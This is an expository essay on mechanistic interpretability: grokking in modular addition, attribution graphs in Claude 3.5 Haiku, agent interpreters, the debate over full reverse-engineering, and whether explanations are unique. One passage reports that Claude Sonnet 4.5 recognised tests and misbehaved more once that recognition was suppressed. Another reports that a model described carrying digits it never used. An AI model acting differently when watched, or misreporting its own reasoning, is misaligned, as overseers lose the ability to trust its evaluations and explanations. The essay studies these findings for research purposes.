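### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, and studied it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. A total of 113 or more starts again from 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and learned to get nearly all the others right, which it could not have done by memorising answers.

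The network turned out to represent numbers as angles, like a dial that turns 14/113 of a full circle, about 44.6°, for every 1 added. Adding 100 turns the dial twelve full circles plus 140°, and adding 50 turns it six more plus 70°, so it ends up at 210°. Adding 37 would leave it in the same place, because 37 is 113 less than 150 and 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

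cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 140° and 70°, the first line gives (−0.77)(0.34) − (0.64)(0.94), or about −0.86, and the second gives about −0.50. These are the cosine and sine of 210°.

To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate from 0 to 112 by the cosine of the angle between the dial's position, s, and the position for that candidate, c. This score is a weighted sum of cos s and sin s, because cos(s − c) = cos s · cos c + sin s · sin c, and cos c and sin c can be fixed weights for each candidate. The correct answer, 37, scores cos 0° = 1.

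One dial is not enough, though. The number 45 is eight steps further on, and eight steps of 44.6° come to 357°, nearly a full turn, so 45 scores 0.998. The network uses five dials, whose steps are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113 of a circle. On the dial with steps of 35/113, 45 lies almost opposite 37 and scores −0.99. If all five dials counted equally, 37 would have a total of 5 and 45 would have about 1.4. (The real network gives the dials somewhat different weights.)

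Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation against the network in several ways. The weights leading from the hidden units to the output scores consist almost entirely of the sines and cosines for these five dials, with a remainder of less than 0.55%. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a formula involving a single dial, and replacing their activity with the formula did not change the network's accuracy. The network became clearly worse when the researchers erased any one of the five dials from the output, but it improved when they erased everything else, with the loss falling by 70%.

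The explanation also accounted for a sudden improvement during training. For thousands of rounds the network did well on the sums it had seen and badly on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 rounds, it suddenly began to get the rest right, a phenomenon called grokking. Once the researchers knew about the dials, they could measure how much earlier versions of the network relied on them. The rotation method had been forming since about round 1,400, while the scores on unseen sums stayed flat. The scores jumped later, as the network shed the answers it had memorised. This only partly answers Stein and Raidl, who argue that training is opaque even to people who can inspect everything, because Nanda and colleagues still could not predict when the jump would come.

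This network has more than 200,000 weights, so it is a much better test of the observer view than networks A and B. Nobody knew how it worked at first, and people later found out without any change to its weights. The explanation has some gaps. About a sixth of the hidden units do not fit the formula closely, and the checks don't by themselves exclude a rival description. Finding the explanation also took a lot of manual work, on a task whose mathematics people already understood.

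### From small networks to language models

Understanding a small part of a larger network can be enough to predict some of its mistakes. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives the example of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this. Researchers who looked inside found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and anyone who knows about these units can expect labels to cause misclassifications. Kästner and Crook recommend studying complex networks the way biologists study organisms, by identifying parts, working out what they do and altering them experimentally.

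In language models, even identifying the parts is hard. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. One popular remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It converts that activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then uses the list to approximate the original activity. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and nonzero entries. Each entry is called a feature, and many respond to a single recognisable thing each, such as a city or a rhyme.

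Researchers at Anthropic built on this idea in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which has several steps:

1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features stand in for the model's own units.
2. For one particular prompt, they add corrections wherever the stand-in gets the model's activity wrong.
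3. They draw an "attribution graph" showing how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output.
4. They prune the graph, typically removing nine features in ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour it accounts for, and group similar features together by hand.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or activate some of the features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

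Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using 30 million features. When they asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". The graph contained both a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which could reflect a simple learned association, and a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To test the path through Texas, the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated the ones for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

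### How a language model added 36 and 59

The same researchers traced how the model calculates 36 + 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other used only the last digits. It contained a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which led to "ends in 5". The model answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

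When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They computed another graph for this longer conversation and found the same two paths, with no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums through a separate process that gave it no access to the method. Asking a network how it works may therefore be a poor substitute for examining its computation, even when it gives the right answer and a sensible explanation.

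The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume's publication year is 36 plus the year before the journal first appeared. Since that earlier year ends in 9, the sum ends in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, it predicted 1998. Someone who had only seen the model do sums would have been unlikely to expect this connection.

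These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested a stand-in for a smaller model, without the corrections and excluding the easiest prompts, and its most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. With the corrections, the stand-in matches the original exactly on the prompt being studied, but it may do so by a different mechanism, which is why the experiments on the original model matter.

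The graphs also had a more specific gap. Transformers contain attention layers, which move information from one part of a text to another. The method recorded what these layers moved, but did not explain how the model selected where to move it from. In the sentence about Dallas, a graph could show information about the city arriving at the end of the sentence, but not why the model had moved it there. Anthropic's researchers later reported on their website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that they had extended the graphs to cover this selection. The extension confirmed some hypotheses from the earlier work they had been unable to test, and revealed mechanisms they had not expected.

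Anthropic admits in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, its summary of the work for a general audience, that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do."

### AI agents that explain networks

People did most of the interpreting in these studies, and there are far more features than people to look at them. In 2026, several groups tried giving some of the work to AI agents, language models that can plan, write and run code, and act on the results.

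In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language model agents a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, and asked what each component did. The agent examined a component's activity, proposed a hypothesis, and wrote a program to test it by altering the component. If the test refuted the hypothesis, the agent tried another. The 84 circuits came from small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as one that tracks the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". The agents' explanations could therefore be checked against the correct ones.

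The agents had to give each of 163 components one of five labels, such as "aggregator" for a component that collects information from several positions. The best agent got 79% right, while always choosing the most common label would have got 44%. The best score for working out what the whole circuit did was 83%. The agents did worse at describing a component's role in their own words, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1. They usually began with reasonable hypotheses but often failed to test them properly, because the test was incomplete or the code did not run.

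Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a language model that nobody had trained to follow a known program. One agent correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components, and another explained 6 correctly and 3 in part. This test is more realistic than the main one, but unlike in the main one, an agent may remember a published explanation of a well-known circuit instead of working it out. In both tests, the agents received a circuit that somebody had already located.

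Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, used agents to look for features as well as explain them. An agent proposed competing explanations of a feature and wrote prompts to distinguish between them. These explanations were better than those an AI gave in a single attempt, which had been the usual way of labelling features automatically.

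Language models have improved since these experiments, so today's agents would probably score higher. It is less clear that they could handle the cases people most want explained. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (November 2026) notes that most of the field's successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. When an agent fails during a long job, the cause may be small errors that build on each other over many steps, and tracing one token on one prompt explains little of that.

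### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

Some of the people who know these methods best have lowered their expectations. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring its progress on them. Neel Nanda, who runs the team and had led the work on modular addition, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin.

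*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's reasons. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping that they would give a readable version of any activity inside a model. The reconstructions became more accurate, but the team could not say how accurate they had to be or what a smaller error meant for understanding. It learned more by using the features in practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, but this was largely false.

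The team was more impressed by a simpler success at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern of activity that went with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used this case to argue for simple methods with a clear purpose. The researchers had answered an important question about the model while knowing very little about how it worked.

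Leo Gao of OpenAI, who said in 2024 that we do not understand neural networks, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares the modest approach to changing settings in broken software until it works. Without knowing the cause, a programmer cannot predict when it will break again or tell which changes are dangerous. He also thinks the field is making progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model identifies the recipient in an unfinished sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units, but it does so in new models that it trained to be simpler inside.

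Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker tests. He takes this to mean there is plenty of room for measurable progress.

A commenter on his post doubted that the goal makes sense, because a language model has absorbed more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question would not help, because to be certain of the answer you would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes it. Nobody can survey a language model the way anyone can see that network B has no third unit. The commenter added that when researchers disable one part of a real model, other parts sometimes compensate, which makes the problem worse because the disabled part can look less important than it is.

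This is a good objection to hoping for certainty, but it concerns how much a person can hold in mind, so it doesn't support the idea that the mechanism is hidden from every observer. Gao can also settle for less than certainty. Nanda and colleagues never accounted for every unit in their addition network, but we know much more about it than we did.

Others worry about the effects of the pragmatic turn. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if work on understanding has to compete with methods that never look inside a network, the projects that survive will be those that outperform those methods, whether or not anybody learns how the network works. A commenter on the DeepMind post made the related point that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what use their theories would be.

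*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, also describes a growing concern that the field has produced little of practical value. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds with examples. In one, the discovery of "induction heads", parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led engineers to design better versions of a rival type of network. Engineers used the explanation to build something that worked, which is also evidence that the explanation was right.

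### A network with 432 weights

After this debate, the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, published *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks meant as test cases for attempts to understand neural networks fully. The networks' main task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

ARC sets a demanding standard for an explanation of a network. It should yield an estimate, from the weights alone, of how often the network is right, and this estimate should be at least as good as one from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. For a network with 10 weights that takes lists of two numbers, ARC's analysis predicted about one error in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC thinks it more or less understands another network with 32 weights.

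ARC has only partly explained a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest number in a list of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its 16 hidden units track the largest number so far, or the largest number when one position is left out. The second quantity is useful because leaving the 9 out of the list 3, 9, 5 makes 5 the largest number, and 5 is the second-largest in the full list. ARC used this idea to design a slightly bigger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have too many connections to separate in this way, and ARC could not match them to anything in its own design.

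This is a problem for Søgaard, who knew of no small model whose outputs are opaque. The network's 432 weights would fit on a single page, and experts have worked hard to understand them. He could fairly reply that ARC's standard is unusually strict and that the network is partly understood by ordinary standards. Nanda and colleagues didn't have to meet ARC's standard when they explained an addition network roughly 500 times as large. Even so, the comparison suggests that size matters less than whether the weights follow a pattern people can find. The addition network repeats one trick five times, while the smaller network seems to contain several that overlap.

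### What success and failure are evidence of

These successes give the argument from unchanged weights more real cases. They explain nearly the whole mechanism of the addition network, but only fragments of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those fragments come from the prompts on which the method worked, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the model. Better tools may explain the other three quarters of the prompts, but those prompts may also be harder to explain.

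A failed attempt to explain a network is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the cause could be the tool, the effort or the network. In March 2025, nobody could tell from the attribution graphs alone whether attention patterns could be explained. The graphs didn't explain them because the method left them out. Similarly, the corrections in an attribution graph might reflect something in the model that has no readable description, or only a transcoder with too few features.

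Wiblin reports that the field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, so there is now a stronger answer to Jaynes's question about how hard anyone has looked. If hundreds of people with improving tools keep failing to explain a network with 432 weights, it becomes more likely that no short explanation exists. But showing that the remaining ignorance is due to the network would take an argument about the network itself, such as a proof that it has no short description, rather than more failures.

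### When the machine understands and its user does not

If AI agents take over the work, the best-informed observer of a network may no longer be a person. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from December 2025, proposes pursuing this deliberately by training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of another network's insides, such as predicting what will happen when someone disables certain units. With enough data, the assistant might understand the network completely. To make its knowledge available to people, one version requires the assistant to reduce what it finds to a short list of concepts, which a second component uses to answer a user's questions.

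If this works, it will be an impressive new example supporting the observer view, but the engineers will still not understand the network themselves. How much they learn will depend on the answers they get.

They will also have a second network that nobody understands. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes this complaint about existing tools that describe a model's activity in words. Users cannot trace each part of the explanation to the activity that produced it, and the tool may invent thoughts the model never had. The example of 36 + 59 shows how convincing an invented explanation can be. Good predictions don't show that an assistant knows how a network works either, because it could predict the outputs perfectly just by running a copy of the network. Predicting the effects of disabling units is a better test of knowledge about the parts, but the assistant could use a copy to pass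 that test too.

An AI assistant can help a person understand a network by making claims she can check without knowing how the assistant arrived at them. If it reports that network A's output depends only on the sum of its inputs, an engineer can try several pairs of inputs with the same sum, then confirm the claim from the nine weights. She now understands A as well as if she had noticed the pattern herself. Khan and colleagues' agents produce explanations of this type, with hypotheses in plain English and code that anyone can rerun. If the shortest true explanation of some behaviour involved a million weights, the assistant could tell her what the network would do next, but she would still not know how it worked.

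## Whether a network has one mechanism to be found

People who say they do not know a network's mechanism assume that it has one. This could be true even if networks trained for the same task use different methods, since each may have its own mechanism. It is more troubling if contradictory explanations fit the same network, because then it is unclear what people are ignorant of.

### Different networks, different methods

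Networks A and B were designed to do the same task in different ways. To see whether training also leads to different methods, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. Some seemed to use the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which the 2023 paper, *The Clock and the Pizza*, calls the Clock. Others seemed to use a new method, the Pizza.

The Pizza method marks both numbers on the rim of a dial and finds the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling 2 gives their sum, 4. The point halfway between 8 and 8 is 8, and doubling it gives 16, which is also 4 on a clock. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its halfway point on the line from 2 to 8, so the network only has to find the line nearest to that point.

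This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. 1 and 7 should give 8, and 5 and 11 should give 4, but both pairs have their halfway point at the centre. The methods therefore give a candidate answer different scores. If a, b and c are the angles of the two inputs and the candidate, the scores are:

Clock: cos(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos((a − b)/2)| · cos(a + b − c)

With the Pizza, the correct answer's score shrinks as the inputs move apart on the dial. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network with a fixed attention layer. When they left it only one dial, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network got only 33% of sums right with one dial but 91% with three, because different dials fail on different pairs of inputs. A network with a trainable attention layer seemed to use the Clock.

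Two later papers disputed that these were different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that both are versions of one procedure. Each unit responds to a range of neighbouring positions on one dial, and only the correct answer falls within the range on every dial. The procedure resembles finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

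Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and concluded that trained networks do not use the Clock at all. For every pair of inputs, they plotted the joint activity of all the units that belong to one dial. The Clock would put every point on the rim of a circle, while the Pizza would spread the points across a disc. The network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a Clock produced a disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable.

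This casts doubt on one step in Nanda and colleagues' explanation of their network, the multiplication of cosines and sines. It doesn't affect the parts of the explanation about the dials or about how the network scores candidates. But the explanation may have been wrong about how the network combines its two inputs, even though it had passed several demanding tests.

Larger networks may differ more from one another. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares language models with about a billion weights and finds that they reach the same abilities through different internal arrangements. It likens asking for "the circuit" behind an ability to asking for "the protein for vision", which differs among vertebrates, octopuses and insects. Octopus vision still works in some particular way that a biologist can discover.

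### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of interpretability research lead to a single explanation of a given network. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics to mean that the available evidence singles out one explanation and rules out its rivals. Two explanations are rivals if they cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different units.

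The networks had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units, and they learned exclusive or, the task of networks A and B. They were small enough for a computer to check a vast number of possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues used two tests:

- **Deletion.** They removed units and connections and kept every circuit that could still do the task alone. They then labelled each remaining unit with a logical function, such as "both" or "neither", that fitted its activity.
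- **Swapping.** They started from an algorithm, such as "at least one, and not both", and looked for units that might hold its intermediate results. They recorded such a unit's activity on one input, forced the unit to repeat it on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted.

In one network, 85 circuits passed the deletion test perfectly. They had an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels each, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms in the swapping test on this network. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network's units.

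As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the deletion test and from 8 to 3,700 under the swapping test. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation that passed the swapping test, and none had exactly one that passed the deletion test. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

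Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They conclude that current standards cannot guarantee a unique explanation, but leave open whether one is needed, since an explanation may be useful for prediction and control even if it is not unique.

The numbers are less alarming when we look at how the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 sets of labels for one circuit, and two of these sets differ only in their description of a single unit. That unit receives signals from two others, labelled "not both" and "neither". In one set it is on when at least one of those two is on, and in the other it copies "not both". The descriptions conflict only if "neither" is on while "not both" is off, which can't happen because the network's two inputs would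 have to be both off and both on at the same time.

Other labels differ in how they round a unit's activity. One unit has roughly three levels of activity, depending on whether neither, one or both of the inputs are on. Some explanations group the middle level with the level for neither input and call the unit "not both", while others group it with the level for both inputs and call the unit "neither". Both labels omit part of what the unit does, because the method allows only labels with two values.

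### What an explanation has to do

How much these disagreements matter depends on what an explanation of a mechanism is for. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat such an explanation as a kind of causal explanation, which should identify what makes a difference to the output and what would happen if things were different, including if someone intervened to change a step.

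Nobody could discover just by running network B whether it adds its two units or picks the larger one. At least one unit is always 0, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive, so both methods would give the same result for every input. We can find out by forcing both units to 1. B then outputs 2, so it adds them.

An explanation can also pass one intervention test and fail another. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked out 12 units in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the chosen units the activity they had on questions about other countries, hardly anything changed. The model relied on the units being active, but there was no sign that they carried information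 about a particular capital.

A good explanation also has to work for inputs that weren't used to find it, as the description of B did for (0.5, 0.5). Kästner and Crook argue that judging a system's safety also requires understanding how it works as a whole, and object that many tools explain it piece by piece. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that explanations for specialists have to come from a coordinated research programme in which people combine several methods, test hypotheses and refine their theories.

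How much detail is enough depends on the question. The heating engineer only had to know that B measures a difference, but someone who plans to rewire B has to know that it adds its units.

### The tests may be too weak

Méloux and colleagues' result could mean that each network has a single correct explanation, but too many wrong ones pass the tests. The fault would then lie with the observers. A good way to expose a weak test is to try it on something that cannot have the mechanism in question.

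In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed related to the people's emotions, because the analysis checked many spots without allowing for coincidences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper from Méloux's research group, describes similar findings in networks with random weights.

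One of its examples is probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read a piece of information from a network's activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than by guessing. But probes also did so well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights that the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer. Probes can work on a random network because it still turns different words into different numbers, so its activity carries some information about which words a review contains.

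Some findings hold up when compared with random networks. Researchers could read the latitude and longitude of places from another language model's final layers clearly better than from random ones. But much of that information was already in the numbers the model assigns to each word before any further processing.

Random networks can pass the swapping test too. The test needs a translation between the network's activity and the steps of the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights got perfect scores for an algorithm that picks out the recipient in a sentence about Mary and John. The translation accounted for those scores. Geiger and colleagues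 point out that philosophers met this problem decades ago, when critics argued that a loose enough mapping would make almost any physical object count as a computer running any program.

If researchers allow only simple translations, the proof no longer applies, but they may miss information that a network stores in a complicated way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. They also found that as training went on, a simpler translation was enough for a perfect score. This suggests that training gave the network something that the random networks lacked, although the score alone could not show it.

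Better tests can remove false explanations. *The Dead Salmons* analyzes a tiny network that copies its one input to a left unit and a right unit, and outputs 1 if either is on. Three explanations pass the deletion test. The output could come from the left unit alone, the right unit alone, or both. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves left and right tied, and no general preference for simplicity can break the tie because the two are mirror images. But if we force the left unit on while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the right-unit explanation predicts 0. Forcing the right unit on refutes the left-unit explanation in the same way, so only the explanation with both units survives.

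The question had one right answer even though the deletion test could not reveal it. The example is easy because we know which intervention to try. Finding the right intervention is most of the problem in a large network, where a spare route may be used only for certain inputs.

### The explanations may be compatible

Some explanations only appear to compete. It is true that network A's output rises and then falls as the sum of its inputs grows, and also that A subtracts twice its second unit from its first. The subtraction is how A produces the rise and fall. McCracken and colleagues similarly point out that breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a map of connections, is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the places still to visit in a linked list or in a queue.

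Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by comparing only explanations that simplify the network in the same way. However, two circuits found by the same method can still be partial views of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for the circuits that five language models use to copy text, such as continuing "A B C D … A B C" with D. They varied only how common the words were and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for rare words were larger, as if the models had a special mechanism for them.

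But connections that appeared only in the circuits for rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with equally common words gave different circuits. The search deletes connections that seem to make little difference, so if two connections do the same job, it may delete either one and then have to keep the other. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

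*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. A language model's choice between two answers depends on a sum of many small contributions. The number of ways to select some of a network's connections increases so fast with the network's size that very different selections are bound to have nearly the same total. If the total favors one answer by a clear margin, these small differences do not change the model's choice.

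Yavuz found something similar with questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from him to the villain, Scar. Replacing the activity of 12 units with their activity on a question about the hero often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no unit in common could each change it too. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had a modest preference for the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. We would expect this pattern if many units each contributed a small amount to a single total. Different subsets could then each change the answer, especially when the preference was weak, without being rival mechanisms.

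*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that reasonable choices about how to run an analysis can change the resulting circuit, and that the circuits in its own experiments are not functionally interchangeable. Researchers who find two circuits therefore have to test whether one can replace the other, as Makou and colleagues did.

### There may be nothing further to know

Two explanations could make the same predictions for every input and every intervention, yet describe the network differently. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. On this reading, the question of which explanation is correct has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether a carton of six eggs is really two rows of three or three columns of two. Someone who can't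 say which explanation is correct is therefore not missing any information about the network.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls the existence of equally good rival explanations "a structural feature of inference from finite evidence". It also describes constructive empiricism, a philosophical attitude that suits this situation. With this attitude, researchers can use the features from a sparse autoencoder to predict and control a model without claiming that those features are the model's real concepts.

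If researchers have tried only some interventions, however, they may have missed a fact that would decide between the explanations, as there was with the left and right units. "Ignorance" is the wrong word only if the explanations agree on everything that anyone could try. This condition is clearer for networks than for most natural systems, because the weights determine what a network would do for every input and under every intervention. If two explanations agree about all of that, no hidden fact about the network favours one over the other.

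*The Dead Salmons* argues that a person who wants to find a network's true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. If no possible evidence could do so, it is hard to see what someone would add by insisting that the network still carries out one particular algorithm.

Even then, people could be ignorant of how the network works. Someone who has never opened the carton does not know that it holds six eggs, however we describe their arrangement. Likewise, an engineer who has found none of the equivalent explanations is missing knowledge that she could get from any one of them.

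### What would tell the readings apart

The most useful evidence comes from an input or an intervention for which two explanations predict different results. If an explanation fails such a test, the earlier tests were too weak. The plots of the supposed Clock network were evidence of this kind. A researcher could similarly test the labels "at least one is on" and "copies the 'not both' unit" by forcing "neither" on and "not both" off, a combination that never occurs naturally, and seeing what the next unit does.

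If researchers find no such test, they can look for a fuller description that contains both explanations. For example, the labels "not both" and "neither" were two ways of rounding a unit with three levels, and reporting all three levels removes the need to choose between them. There is nothing further to know only when the explanations agree under every test and no fuller description favours either.

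A computer can search for such tests fairly thoroughly in a network with six hidden units, but not in a language model, where a failed search may only mean that nobody has thought of the right intervention. *The Dead Salmons* also points out that identifiability depends both on the network and on which questions people ask and which explanations they allow, much as opacity does on the relational view. It advises reporting every explanation that survives instead of picking one. With the left and right units, someone who had run only the deletion test could already report that either unit is enough, so an engineer would know that removing just one would not switch off the behaviour.

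## Whether some limits bind every observer

To find which parts of a network do a task, a researcher could in principle try every combination of parts. Six hidden units have only 64 combinations, but 100 components have 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion combinations every second would need about 4 × 10^13 years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times as fast would hardly help, because it could handle only ten more components in the same time.

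Some questions about networks may be beyond every observer that could actually exist, though not beyond Laplace's demon, which has unlimited knowledge and computing power. If so, they are the best support so far for the system view, which holds that not knowing how a network works is a fact about the network.

### Why a large count does not prove that a problem is hard

Suppose a bank's system is a single unit that takes 100 yes-or-no facts about an applicant and approves the loan if their weighted sum is at least zero. It turns someone down, and she asks for the smallest number of facts that would have to change for her to be approved. The bank can find this number without checking all 2^100 sets of facts she could change. It can work out how much each change would add to her total, sort the 100 results, and make the most helpful changes first until the total reaches at least zero. This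 gives the smallest number because if the five most helpful changes are not enough, no other five will be.

A proof that a problem is hard therefore has to rule out every shortcut, including methods that do no searching. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow relays an absurd example in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). To find out whether a party includes k people who all know one another, we turn the table of who knows whom into a list of numbers called eigenvalues, and answer yes if two numbers at prime positions in the list differ by more than 1/k. This method doesn't work, but a proof of hardness has to rule it out, along with infinitely many others.

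### What computer scientists mean by hard

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A method that takes n² steps for n components takes 10,000 steps for 100 components and 10,201 for 101. If a method tries every subset of the components, each added component doubles the number of steps. Computer scientists usually call polynomial-time methods efficient.

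P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some efficient method can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that someone could check efficiently. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where finding the solution can be slow but checking a completed grid takes seconds.

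A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and we can efficiently translate every other NP question into it. An efficient method for one NP-complete question would therefore give us an efficient method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists (P ≠ NP).

### Easy questions about trees, hard questions about networks

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these classes to compare kinds of model. They imagined a journal whose machine-learning system rejects a paper, and an author who wants to know why. The answer might be that the system would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas, that it rejects every paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, or that it accepts only one in 20 of the papers that do not cite the journal.

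Barceló and colleagues turned these answers into exact questions about models whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and also asked whether a proposed reason is correct.

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Single unit | Multilayer network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would changing at most k inputs reverse it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Are there k inputs whose values guarantee it, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
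| Do the values of these particular inputs guarantee it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give the output 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

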